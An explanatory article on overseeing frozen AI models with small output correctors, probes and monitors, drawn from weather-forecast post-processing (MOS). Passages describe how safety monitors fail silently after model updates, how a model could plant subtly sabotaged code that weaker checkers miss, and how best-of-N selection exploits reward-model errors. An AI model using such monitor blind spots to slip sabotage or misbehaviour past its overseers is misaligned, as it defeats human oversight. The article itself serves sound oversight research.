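# Using small output correctors to oversee frozen AI models

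## What an output correction layer is

An output correction layer is a small learned component that changes what a large model produces while the large model itself stays as it was. Take a weather model that forecasts the temperature at one station two degrees too warm, day after day. Nobody has to rebuild the weather model to deal with this. A one-line equation takes each forecast, subtracts two degrees and passes on the result. Antolik (2012), in *Model Output Statistics (MOS)*, a lecture from the US National Weather Service, gives the usual form:

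F′ = F − bias, where bias = (1/N) Σ (F(t) − O(t))

F is today's forecast, and F′ is the corrected forecast. The bias is the average gap between the forecast F(t) and the observation O(t) over the past N days, where N is typically 7 to 30.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the equivalent for AI models that write text. They trained a small language model to read a user's question and a large model's answer, then write a better answer. The user sees only the small model's answer.

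In both cases, the large model is the *base model* and the small component is the *corrector*. The base model produces *raw output*, and the system releases *corrected output* after the corrector has acted.

### Two kinds of base model

A numerical weather model is a physics simulation that starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid and calculates, in short time steps, how pressure, wind, temperature and moisture will change. The grid is coarse compared with the places people want forecasts for. In the mid-1960s, the grid points of the main US model were 381 km apart, according to *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), a first-hand history by one of the inventors of the correction method. The model that followed in 1966 had a lowest layer roughly 500 metres deep (Dallavalle, 2020, *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in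 the United States National Weather Service*). A single temperature for a layer that thick cannot represent the reading of a thermometer two metres above a valley floor. Because the valley is always there, part of the error recurs every day, and an equation can remove that part.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token of the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called hidden activations. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer does with its input. From the last list, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The model converts the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) uses Gemma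 4 E2B as a base model. This small model has 35 layers, 1,536 numbers in each list and 262,144 possible next tokens.

A base model is *frozen* when its weights (or, for a weather model, its equations and settings) stay the same while the corrector is trained and used. Kishore's corrector reads the last layer's activations and adds a learned adjustment to the logits before the system picks a token. It has about 34 million trainable parameters, 0.73% of the size of the base model's text component. Ji and colleagues' corrector acts later, on the finished answer.

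Freezing the generator also means that the corrector trains on errors from the same model that will run in deployment. *BackPlay* (2026) describes a correction component for a diffusion language model, a type that fills in many tokens at once and can revise them. If the generator kept training alongside the corrector, the mix of errors would shift during training.

"Frozen" means only that the corrector does not change the base model. The model's owner can still replace it, and the owner is often not the corrector's developer. In the US weather service, one centre developed the weather models and a separate laboratory developed the corrections. A company that puts a corrector behind another company's AI model is in much the same position as that laboratory.

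### Model output statistics

The weather method is called model output statistics, or MOS. NOAA's *What is MOS?* reproduces Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry's 1972 definition of it as an objective forecasting technique that works out "a statistical relationship between a predictand and variables forecast by a numerical model". A predictand is the thing to forecast, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature at one airport. Developers collect a weather model's past forecasts, pair them with the weather later observed at the station, and fit an equation by regression. They apply the equation to new forecasts from the same model. The equation can also include recent observations and facts about the location and climate.

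MOS can do more than subtract a bias. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Model output statistics* describes using it both to correct variables that the model forecasts and to predict variables that it does not. The second use mattered more early on, because the models of the 1960s forecast pressure patterns, wind and perhaps moisture, and a statistical step had to turn these into a daily maximum temperature.

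An older alternative, *perfect prog*, fits its equations to observations alone and then applies them to any model's forecasts as if those forecasts were correct. It needs no archive of past forecasts. However, UCAR's training course *Intelligent Use of Model-Derived Products* explains that perfect prog cannot allow for a particular model's systematic errors, because the data used to fit its equations included no model's errors.

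The first MOS product, a wind forecast for 105 stations in the eastern United States, went out in June 1968. The method got its name in 1969. On January 1, 1972, MOS rain probabilities for the whole contiguous United States replaced a product that forecasters at the national centre had prepared by hand. Glahn reports that in a year of testing, the equations produced better forecasts than the national centre's forecasters did and, except in the first forecast period, forecasts about as good as those of local forecasters.

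The method was meant from the start for a stable numerical model, but weather models have seldom stayed stable. In a 1968 conference paper that Dallavalle quotes, Glahn and Lowry warned that the model should change little while the sample accumulates and "still be essentially the same when the technique is used".

By April 2012, according to Antolik, the system ran 9 million regression equations and issued 75 million forecasts a day. About a dozen meteorologists developed and maintained it, and it used 180 minutes of supercomputer time daily. The National Weather Service (2020) has since ended active development of MOS and shifted its work to the National Blend of Models, which combines forecasts from several models. The National Weather Service's *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) set October 6, 2026, as the last day for both the North American Mesoscale model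 and the MOS equations that depend on it. The National Weather Service (2025) had already advised users to switch to the blend or to the MOS of another weather model.

### Correcting, blocking, flagging and retraining

A corrector passes on a changed output. Several other tools sit in the same place in a system and do something else.

Some of these layers only block text. Safety filters such as Llama Guard are separate models that screen what goes into a language model or what comes out. *HyperSafe* (2026) instead attaches a small side network to a frozen model. The network computes a safety score for each prompt, which determines whether the system answers or refuses. With both methods, the user receives either the base model's unchanged answer or a refusal.

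A *monitor* scores and flags behaviour without changing the output, and a person or another part of the system decides what to do next. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) distinguishes monitors that read text from *probes*, which are small classifiers that read the base model's hidden activations. Text monitors are easier to transfer between models. Probes have access to internal states that never appear in the text, but each probe is specific to the model version it was trained on.

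Correctors often contain a monitor. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general scheme for correcting finished answers. A critic takes the question and the answer and returns feedback, which can be as simple as 0 for bad and 1 for good. A refining model then uses all three to write a new answer. The critic alone can only flag faults, and adding the refining model makes the system a corrector. The system may then fail because the critic misses a fault or because the refining model repairs it badly.

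Retraining changes the base model's own behaviour. It can fix more than a corrector can, but it can also do more damage. Kishore's comparison illustrates both, using LoRA, a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute and adds small trainable matrices inside the model's layers. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, but the added matrices alter the computation throughout the model, so the result is in effect a different model. On a 60-question exam, the base model got 7 answers right, the corrected system 32 and the LoRA version 50. On 200 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the base model and the corrected system both got 125 right, while the LoRA version got 64. All 60 exam questions were in the training data, so the exam scores are weak evidence of how well either method handles unfamiliar errors. The LoRA version's drop on MMLU is too large to be due to chance,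 even on a test of only 200 questions.

### Why an overseer might want a corrector

Some correctors need no access to the base model's weights. Ji and colleagues' corrector takes in text and outputs text, so they could apply it to the outputs of GPT-4, which outsiders can access only through OpenAI's interface. Kishore's method, however, needs the logits and the last layer's activations, which rules out most commercial models unless the developer cooperates.

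Correctors also take few resources to train. Ji and colleagues estimate that, for a 70-billion-parameter base model, the two standard ways of retraining on human preferences take 11.25 and 22.5 times the resources of training their 7-billion-parameter corrector. Kishore trained the logit corrector in about 25 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. It ran slowly, at around a second per token, because the set-up recomputed the whole text at every step.

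An overseer can switch a corrector off and get back exactly the raw output, because the base model has not changed. This also makes it easy to compare the system with and without the corrector. By contrast, an overseer can undo a retraining run only if they have kept the old model.

### Measures of error

The usual measure of error for forecasts of a quantity is the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the misses regardless of direction. If a model misses by +3, +1, +4 and 0 degrees on four days, its mean absolute error and its bias are both 2 degrees. Subtracting the bias from each forecast leaves misses of +1, −1, +2 and −2. The bias is now zero, but the mean absolute error has fallen only to 1.5 degrees, because the correction removes the part of the error that was the same every day and leaves the variation from day to day.

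Monitors classify cases, so they need other measures. A typical monitor scores every prompt and flags those at or above a threshold. *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

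*Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate* uses a threshold, which the tester sets so that a chosen share of harmless prompts, say 1%, triggers a flag. Recall is the share of harmful prompts the monitor catches at that threshold. With 10,000 harmless prompts and 20 harmful ones, a monitor with 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate raises 100 false alarms and catches 18 harmful prompts. Duan reports recall at 1% and at 5% alongside AUC, because the measures can differ considerably. After model updates, the median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUC but 10 percentage points of recall at the 1% rate.

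### What dependable control means

MOS corrections suit most days but, according to UCAR's course, work less well in outlying cases. NOAA lists systematic errors tied to particular weather situations among the things MOS does not correct. A weather service can accept these limits because its forecasts still improve on average, but someone overseeing an AI model may care most about the outlying cases.

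A corrector that improves answers on average can still make a particular model's answers worse. On one set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector of Ji and colleagues improved helpfulness by an average of 16.1% across eleven base models, but it made the answers of one of them, Llama2-70B-Chat, 6.6% less helpful.

Dependable control therefore requires a known failure rate on the behaviour that matters. For a corrector, this means knowing the share of faulty raw outputs that remain faulty after correction and the share of sound outputs that the corrector makes faulty. Both must be measured on the system as it runs in practice, with the thresholds in use. The overseer also needs to know when either rate changes. Otherwise, there can be a *silent failure*, a loss of accuracy that the system's own scores and alarms do not show.

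Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how this can happen to a monitor. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 such comparisons, AUC changed by at most 0.0058, so checking it would not have revealed a problem. Yet in the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC measures only how prompts are ranked, so it doesn't change when an update raises every score by the same amount, even though this pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate can also miss the problem, because the tester resets the threshold for each measurement and the deployed system does not. In one of the 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate fell to half or less, making the filter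 more permissive than its settings implied. Such a drop is harder to notice than a rise, because users complain about false alarms but have no reason to complain about requests that go through.

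## Deciding whether a fault can be corrected from outside the model

A corrector can remove only *systematic* error, the part that someone with enough past cases could predict from the information available when the output appears. The simplest kind is a constant bias, but systematic error can also vary with the situation. If a model forecasts temperatures that are too low over mountains and too high over plains, its average bias may be close to zero, but a corrector that can distinguish mountains from plains can still remove much of the error.

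### What weather corrections remove

Weather forecasts go wrong mainly because the model may represent the atmosphere badly, or because the run may start from a slightly wrong estimate of the current weather, an error that grows during the simulation. Vannitsem and Nicolis (2008), in *Dynamical properties of Model Output Statistics forecasts*, studied MOS in small chaotic systems, sets of equations in which tiny initial differences grow quickly. MOS partly corrected both kinds of error, but became less effective when errors in the starting state were much larger than errors in the model.

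Vannitsem (2008), in *Dynamical Properties of MOS Forecasts*, looked for the same pattern in real forecasts for Belgium from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, fitting the equations on two years of forecasts and testing them on the next two. Correction clearly improved forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground, but brought no substantial improvement at the 850 hPa level, roughly 1.5 km up, where random errors in the starting state dominate. Near the ground, much of the error recurred. At Elsenborn, in eastern Belgium, the model's starting temperature was off by an average of 1.82 °C, the kind of offset a regression can subtract.

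For a regression with one input, the gain has an exact form:

corrected error = raw error − (β − 1)²σ² − (mean observation − mean forecast)²

Both errors are mean squared errors, β is the slope of the fitted line and σ² is the variance of the raw forecasts. The last term comes from removing the average offset, and the middle term comes from stretching or shrinking the forecasts' swings. At long range, when the raw forecast has little connection with the coming weather, β falls and the corrected forecast moves towards the long-term average. Its squared error is smaller, but it contains no more information than the raw forecast. A corrector could likewise improve a language model's average score by making every answer vaguer.

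In *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, Inoue and Kawabata (2025) used a neural network to correct forecasts for central Japan. Their base model was the Japan Meteorological Agency's global ensemble, which runs one weather model 51 times from slightly different starting points. They trained the network on 2017 to 2020 forecasts from the control run, which has an unaltered starting point, then applied it separately to each of the 51 members for 2022. The control run's root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, fell by about 1.2 K, or 46%. Its average bias fell by only 0.18 K. The raw ensemble was too cold over mountains and too warm over plains, so these errors largely cancelled in the average, but the network could still learn to correct them.

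The network was much less effective at reducing the differences between members. Before correction, the altered runs' error was about 0.14 K larger than the control run's, and afterwards the gap was about 0.20 K. Inoue and Kawabata suggest that the network mainly removes errors common to all members, such as those from the coarse grid, and leaves those that come from each member's starting point. Networks trained on an altered member or on the ensemble average did about as well as the one trained on the control run, which supports this explanation. The evidence is indirect because the gap compares the sizes of the members' total errors and does not isolate the part they share.

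In one case from the same study, the input was too poor to correct. On June 30, 2022, temperatures in the region passed 39°C. The corrected ensemble forecast from three days earlier showed a larger hot area than the raw one, but its peak was still too low. A corrected forecast from a separate, more detailed regional model came closer. Inoue and Kawabata blame both the network and the limited information in the coarse forecasts. Their design also prevented the network from outputting a temperature more than 3 K above the highest one on the raw forecast map.

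### How much recalibration can remove

When an AI model states a confidence with each answer, the error splits exactly into parts that recalibration can and cannot remove. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided it into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

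Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing them requires sorting the answers into groups by stated probability. In each group, p is the stated probability, q is the share of answers that were right, and w is the group's share of all answers. The overall share of right answers is ȳ.

- Reliability, Σ w(p − q)², is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Despite the name, a high value is bad.
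- Resolution, Σ w(q − ȳ)², is the extent to which some groups are right more often than others. A model that states the same confidence every time has zero resolution.
- Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), is the score a model would get by stating ȳ for every answer.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives how much of the error recalibration can remove. In a group of cases where the stated probability is p and the event occurs with frequency q, the average squared error is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Recalibration changes p to q, so the first term becomes zero. The second term does not contain p, so changing the stated probability cannot reduce it.

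Take a model that states 90% confidence in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% in another 100, of which 50 are right:

Reliability = ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.025

Resolution = ½(0.7 − 0.6)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.010

Uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240

Brier score = 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255

This model would have scored better, at 0.240, if it had stated 60% every time. It therefore fails a basic test of usefulness in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), that resolution should be larger than the reliability term. A corrector that changes 90% to 70% and 60% to 50% removes the reliability term and brings the score to 0.230. It cannot lower the score further, because each group still contains the same answers and resolution is still 0.010.

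To get below 0.230, a corrector has to split the groups. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example in which an event has a 90% chance in half of the cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A predictor that states 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that could tell the two halves apart would score 0.09. If the 100 answers stated at 60% were such a mixture, and a corrector could tell which were which, the overall score would fall from 0.230 to 0.150.

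Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this loss *grouping* and distinguish it from the uncertainty that would remain even given the whole input. Recalibration reduces neither. It also does not change how the scores rank the answers, as long as a higher raw score never becomes a lower corrected one. An overseer who accepts answers above a recalibrated threshold could therefore accept the same answers by setting a different threshold on the raw score.

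### What a corrector can add

The same limit applies to correction in general:

1. What a corrector does depends only on what it reads and on what it has learned in training.
2. If two situations produce the same raw output, a corrector that reads only the output must treat them alike.
3. If the two situations call for different outputs, the corrector will get at least one of them wrong.
4. To get both right, it must read something that differs between them, such as the prompt, the base model's activations or a fresh observation.

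A corrector can still fix some faults using what it learned in training. If it has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can use the question to replace the answer "Sydney", even though the raw output doesn't contain the right answer. Any information missing from the output has to come from the corrector's training or from another source it can read.

A corrector that reads a model's logits can use information that is missing from its text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a proposed conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logic problems. Half of the conclusions were valid. The model answered YES every time, so its text did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the gap between its YES and NO logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC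 of 0.887. A probe on the hidden activations reached 0.964. The YES logit was consistently too high, and subtracting one constant from it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, even on logical structures that the researchers had not used to fit the constant.

Comparing the logits with a probe also shows what kind of corrector to build. If the logits rank the cases well, a new threshold may be enough, but if only the probe does, the corrector has to read activations. If neither does, there may be nothing for a corrector to recover. On maze problems with paths too long for the model to follow, Villuri and colleagues found an AUC of 0.54 for the logits and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance.

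A good probe score does not prove that the corrector needs access to the base model, though. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between features of the question, which any model could pick up, and internal states that only the answering model has. On Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, a probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another developer, reached 0.990. An overseer with Phi-3.5-mini would have learned more by running the problem through it than by reading the base model's activations.

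### Three faults

**Habitual overconfidence** is the easiest of the three faults to correct. The overseer checks a sample of answers and replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct. One fitted number can be enough, as in temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same constant. With 100 checked answers, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the overseer needs only a modest amount of data. The correction helps the user see which answers need checking, but it doesn't fix wrong answers. It works only while the model's habits and the mix of questions stay roughly the same.

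Suppose the base model confidently names the wrong author for a book, and the corrector doesn't know the right one. The text doesn't reveal the mistake, but the activations might. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They compared how well a probe and the models' own token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe's relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer. In one setting, a probe on the last layer identified the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

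A corrector can detect a wrong answer without having the right one to replace it. For 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, but the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it to the list of candidate answers themselves. A corrector that chooses among the base model's answers could not have selected it.

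If neither the frozen model nor the corrector has learned a fact, the corrector needs somewhere to look it up. Extra critics do not help with errors that they all miss. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), only new evidence, tools, training data or expertise can reduce those errors.

**Subtly sabotaged code.** The flaw is present in the code, so the information argument does not settle whether a smaller model can correct it. The smaller model reads the flaw but fails to recognise it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves,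 while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake. None of these mistakes was deliberate. Sabotage is probably harder to catch, because the model writing the code can choose flaws that look normal.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that when three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. The paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. This is weak evidence for oversight, because a checker that approved every step would match the share solved correctly. A higher score shows that the checker caught some errors, but it could still have missed most of them.

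When the output is code, the overseer can get new evidence by running it. Tests may expose a flaw that no reader noticed, but they will probably miss one that acts only on a rare input. The smaller model could also discard the program and write its own, which removes the sabotage but also gives up anything that only the larger model can do.

### Limits on shifting a model's answers

Many correctors keep the base model's range of possible answers and change only their probabilities. Theorists usually measure the size of this change as a *KL divergence*, the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the answers that the corrected system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. They then ask how far a score for answer quality, called the reward, can rise for a given divergence. The best possible correction has a known form:

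new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/λ)

The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, so a smaller λ allows bigger changes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gain in average reward is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. They also show how to estimate this gain from samples of the base model's answers, before any training.

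The formula favours answers that the base model already gives fairly often. Suppose sound answers have a reward of 1 and faulty ones 0, and λ is 0.5. The correction multiplies the weight of each sound answer by e², or about 7.4. If 10% of the base model's answers are sound, the share rises to 45%. If only 0.1% are sound, it rises to 0.7%, and an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

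Working from outside the model is not necessarily a handicap by this measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, on safety and summarisation tasks. Its reward came close to the theoretical limit at every N they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for retraining a model, gained much less reward at the same divergence.

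In practice, the reward comes from another model that makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that any method of choosing among sampled answers will, in some cases, fall short of a good comparison system by at least ¼√(C × ε²). Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and C grows as the comparison system's answers become rarer in the base model's output. If good answers make up 1% of that output, C is 100 for a system that gives only good answers. With a typical reward error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shortfall is then at least 0.25. Sampling more answers can make the result worse, because best-of-N then has more chances to find one that the reward model overrates.

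Averaging several reward models reduces the harm, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues' proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. An error that all the models share would remain. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that when the range of possible standards for a good answer is too rich, no learned rule for selecting answers can be reliable in every case.

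These limits do not apply to a corrector that writes its own text, such as the one Ji and colleagues built. It can give an answer that the base model would never give, as long as it has learned the answer or can read it somewhere.

### Correct, block, flag or retrain

To choose between these responses, an overseer needs a checked sample of raw outputs with enough examples of the fault, and should keep part of the sample for testing.

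1. Find out whether anything the corrector could read reveals the fault. Start with the prompt and the text, then try outside sources, logits and activations if the overseer has access to them. At each stage, fit a simple classifier and test how well it separates faulty outputs from sound ones.

2. If something reveals the fault, look for a source of the right output. This could be a fixed adjustment, another answer that the base model gives often enough to sample, the corrector's own knowledge or a database. If there is one, **correct**, as long as the repairs are worth more than the damage. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are faulty, and the corrector repairs 80% of them but spoils 1% of the sound ones. It repairs 80 answers and spoils 99, which is worthwhile only if the original faults are more serious than the new ones.

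3. If the fault is detectable but there is no source of the right output, **block** the answer when a wrong one would do more harm than none. **Flag** it when a person has the time and the means to check. A suspect fact belongs here until the corrector has somewhere to look it up.

4. If nothing reveals the fault, **retrain** when the overseer can change the weights and has examples of the right behaviour, and then repeat the whole procedure, because the result is a different model. Retraining is a poor answer to sabotage that reviewers cannot recognise, since they may approve sabotaged code as training data. In that case, the overseer should either block the whole category, for example by accepting no security-critical code from the model, or send all of it to a more capable reviewer.

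## How forecasters fit a correction

Once a developer knows that a fault recurs and can be predicted from information available to the corrector, they can estimate the correction from past cases. Weather services have done this for single numbers, for ensembles, and for several linked quantities at once. Each of these tasks raises problems that the previous one does not.

### Fitting a MOS equation

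Forecasters start with an archive of past forecasts. *Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance for Short-Range Projections*, by Dallavalle, Erickson and Maloney, describes the US system of the early 2000s. Their laboratory had saved output from the main global model, the Global Forecast System, since April 1997. It stored every forecast on the same 95 km grid even though the model's resolution kept changing, so the archive stayed reasonably uniform. It also discarded five weeks from the summer of 1998, when changes to the model had made its forecasts worse.

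Developers then pair each forecast with what the station observed, so any consistent error in the observations becomes part of the correction. They also have to define the target exactly. The daytime maximum, for example, is the highest temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. local standard time. Stations do not report that figure, so the laboratory estimated it from hourly and six-hourly readings. The automated sensors that replaced human observers could not detect cloud above 12,000 feet, so the developers had to fill the gap with satellite estimates.

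The candidate predictors include the model's forecasts interpolated to the station, the station's elevation and the time of year. For forecasts up to about a day ahead, they also include the station's latest observation. Forecasters encode the time of year as a sine and a cosine, which let the correction change gradually over a season. Dallavalle reports that in early tests these two terms removed most of the monthly bias in maximum temperature forecasts.

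The regression itself finds the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Suppose that raw forecasts of 10, 14, 18 and 22 degrees preceded observed temperatures of 9, 12, 13 and 18. The forecasts average 16 and the observations 13, so:

slope = Σ(F − 16)(O − 13) / Σ(F − 16)² = 56 / 80 = 0.7

intercept = 13 − 0.7 × 16 = 1.8

corrected forecast = 1.8 + 0.7F

The squared errors of the raw forecasts add up to 46. Subtracting the average bias of 3 degrees reduces the total to 10, and the regression reduces it to 2.8. The regression does better because this model's forecasts are 1 or 2 degrees too warm on the cooler days but 4 or 5 degrees too warm on the warmer ones.

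*Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) derives the solution for several predictors, b = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, where each row of H holds one day's predictors, y holds the observations and b holds the coefficients. Developers choose the predictors by *forward selection*. They start with the one that explains the most variance in the observations, then repeatedly add the one that explains the most of the remaining variance, and stop when the next candidate adds too little. According to Kalnay, they usually choose 10 to 20 predictors.

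Antolik gives a real equation with one predictor, fitted to 30 days in January 1994 at Columbus, Ohio:

maximum temperature (°F) = −352 + 0.3 × thickness

The thickness is the forecast vertical distance, in metres, between the levels where the pressure is 1000 and 850 hPa. It increases as the air warms. A thickness of 1,300 m gives a maximum temperature of 38 °F. Thickness alone explained 93.1% of the variance at Columbus, but only 26.8% at Quillayute, on the coast of Washington State.

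Regression can also produce probabilities, if the developer codes each observation as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Antolik's equation for Columbus is:

chance of rain = −0.234 + 0.007 × humidity + 0.478 (only if humidity is at least 70%)

Humidity here is the model's forecast of average relative humidity through a deep layer of air, in percent. A forecast of 60% gives a 19% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% gives an 80% chance. The last term lets a linear equation represent a sudden change. At 30% humidity, the equation gives a chance of −2%, so the system needs another step to raise negative probabilities to zero.

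The US service fits separate equations for the warm season, April to September, and the cool season, October to March. Where possible, it adds 15 days of data at each end of a season so that forecasts don't jump when one set of equations replaces the other. Each lead time also has its own equation, because one fitted to one-day forecasts would put far too much weight on a ten-day forecast. Kalnay notes that at very long range, the squared error of a raw forecast approaches twice the natural variance of the weather plus the square of the model's bias, while the squared error of a regression fitted at that range approaches the natural variance.

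Finally, developers check the equation on data they did not use to fit it. In the four-day example, the average squared error is 2.8 / 4 = 0.7, but this tends to understate the error on new data because the equation's two coefficients were fitted to the same four days. The standard allowance subtracts the two coefficients from the four days, giving 2.8 / 2 = 1.4. Errors on new data can be considerably larger still. Kalnay recommends withholding 10% of the data, fitting on the rest and testing on the withheld part, then repeating this with a different 10% each time. Neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, so withholding a whole season is a harder test. According to Dallavalle, the developers of the first national rain equations did this, fitting on the winter of 1969–70 and testing on the next.

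The gains can be large. For one-day temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997, Kalnay reports a root-mean-square error of 5.36 K for the raw model and 2.29 K for MOS. A regression that used only the model's own temperature forecast reached 2.67 K. Kalnay scored the regression on the same days used to fit it, so 2.67 K understates the error to expect on new days, but the result suggests that a straight line accounts for most of the improvement.

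### Perfect prog or MOS

Perfect prog equations are fitted to observations alone, while MOS equations are also fitted to one model's past forecasts, so only MOS corrects that model's bias. Suppose a station is on average 10 degrees warmer than the air 1.5 km above it, and the model forecasts that air 2 degrees too warm. Perfect prog adds 10 degrees, so its forecasts for the station are 2 degrees too warm. MOS adds 8, and its forecasts are right on average. If a new version of the model no longer has the warm bias, perfect prog forecasts become right on average without refitting, while forecasts from the old MOS equation become 2 degrees too cold.

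Glahn recounts an early case in which perfect prog failed badly. In 1948, William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air. With observed maps, his method picked the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time and beat an official forecaster. With maps that forecasters drew in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecaster. Klein concluded that the maps had to improve, while Glahn later concluded that the equations should be fitted to actual forecasts. Fitting them that way could not have recovered all the accuracy Klein lost, because a poor map contains less information about the coming rain, but it would have given the maps only as much weight as their accuracy justified.

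Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay compared MOS and perfect prog mathematically in *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, and they expect MOS to have lower mean squared error and lower bias. But Dallavalle reports that the early MOS equations for maximum temperature were about as accurate as the perfect prog equations already in use. Perfect prog can draw on decades of observations, while the MOS archive was then at most a few years old.

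Kalnay suggests combining them through a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses one fixed model for the whole period. One regression would convert the current model's forecasts into reanalysis values, and should need only a few coefficients. A second, fitted on decades of data, would convert reanalysis values into station weather. Only the first would depend on the model version. Marzban and colleagues included this hybrid in their comparison and expect MOS to beat it too on squared error and bias, so the hybrid's advantage is that less would need refitting when the model changes.

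Developers of AI correctors face a similar choice. A corrector trained on one language model's recorded mistakes resembles MOS. One that checks answers against a database, and was built without using that model's output, is closer to perfect prog. It will be easier to reuse with the next model, but it cannot adjust for the typical errors of any particular model.

### One station or many

In the system that Dallavalle and colleagues describe, the developers fit separate equations for temperature, dew point and wind at each station that has enough observations, generally at least 200 cases. For almost everything else, including rain, cloud and visibility, they pool stations with similar climates and fit one equation for the whole region.

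Forecasters pool stations mainly because a single station records too few rare events. Over one six-month season at Quillayute, the model's rain forecast explained only 14.2% of the variance in whether at least an inch fell, which Antolik attributes to the short sample and the small number of cases. Pooling 50 stations gives 50 times as many station-days but less than 50 times the information, because one storm can drench many stations at once.

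A pooled equation still gives each station its own forecast, since the predictors take different values at each place. However, it cannot account for one valley being colder than its neighbours unless a predictor such as elevation distinguishes them. Antolik and Baker (2009) explain in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples* that pooled equations fit each location less closely but tend to be less sensitive to local changes in the weather model.

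How many stations to pool depends on how much data there is. Dallavalle reports that the first MOS rain equations pooled every station, because the sample was too small for anything else. Later equations pooled stations by region, and the developers made the regions smaller as the archive grew.

The laboratory's rule of thumb, according to Antolik and Baker, is to use at least two six-month seasons of data from a stable model. Because the warm and cool seasons have separate equations, a full set takes two years. Two seasons of daily forecasts contain about 365 cases per station, well above the minimum of 200, but they sample only two winters or two summers. The rule is not strict. In *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* (2001), Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll found that equations fitted to two recent seasons did worse than those fitted to a longer sample that mixed several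 model versions.

### Correcting an ensemble

An ensemble needs two corrections. Its average, like any forecast, may be biased, and its members may lie too close together, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

A *rank histogram* shows the second fault. For each past case, the forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. With 51 members there are 52 positions, including below the lowest member and above the highest. If the ensemble is sound, the observation is equally likely to fall in any of them, and the histogram is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the observation falls outside its range too often, and the two end bars are tall. An ensemble that is too warm in summer and too cold in winter can produce the same U shape, so forecasters should also draw a separate histogram for each season.

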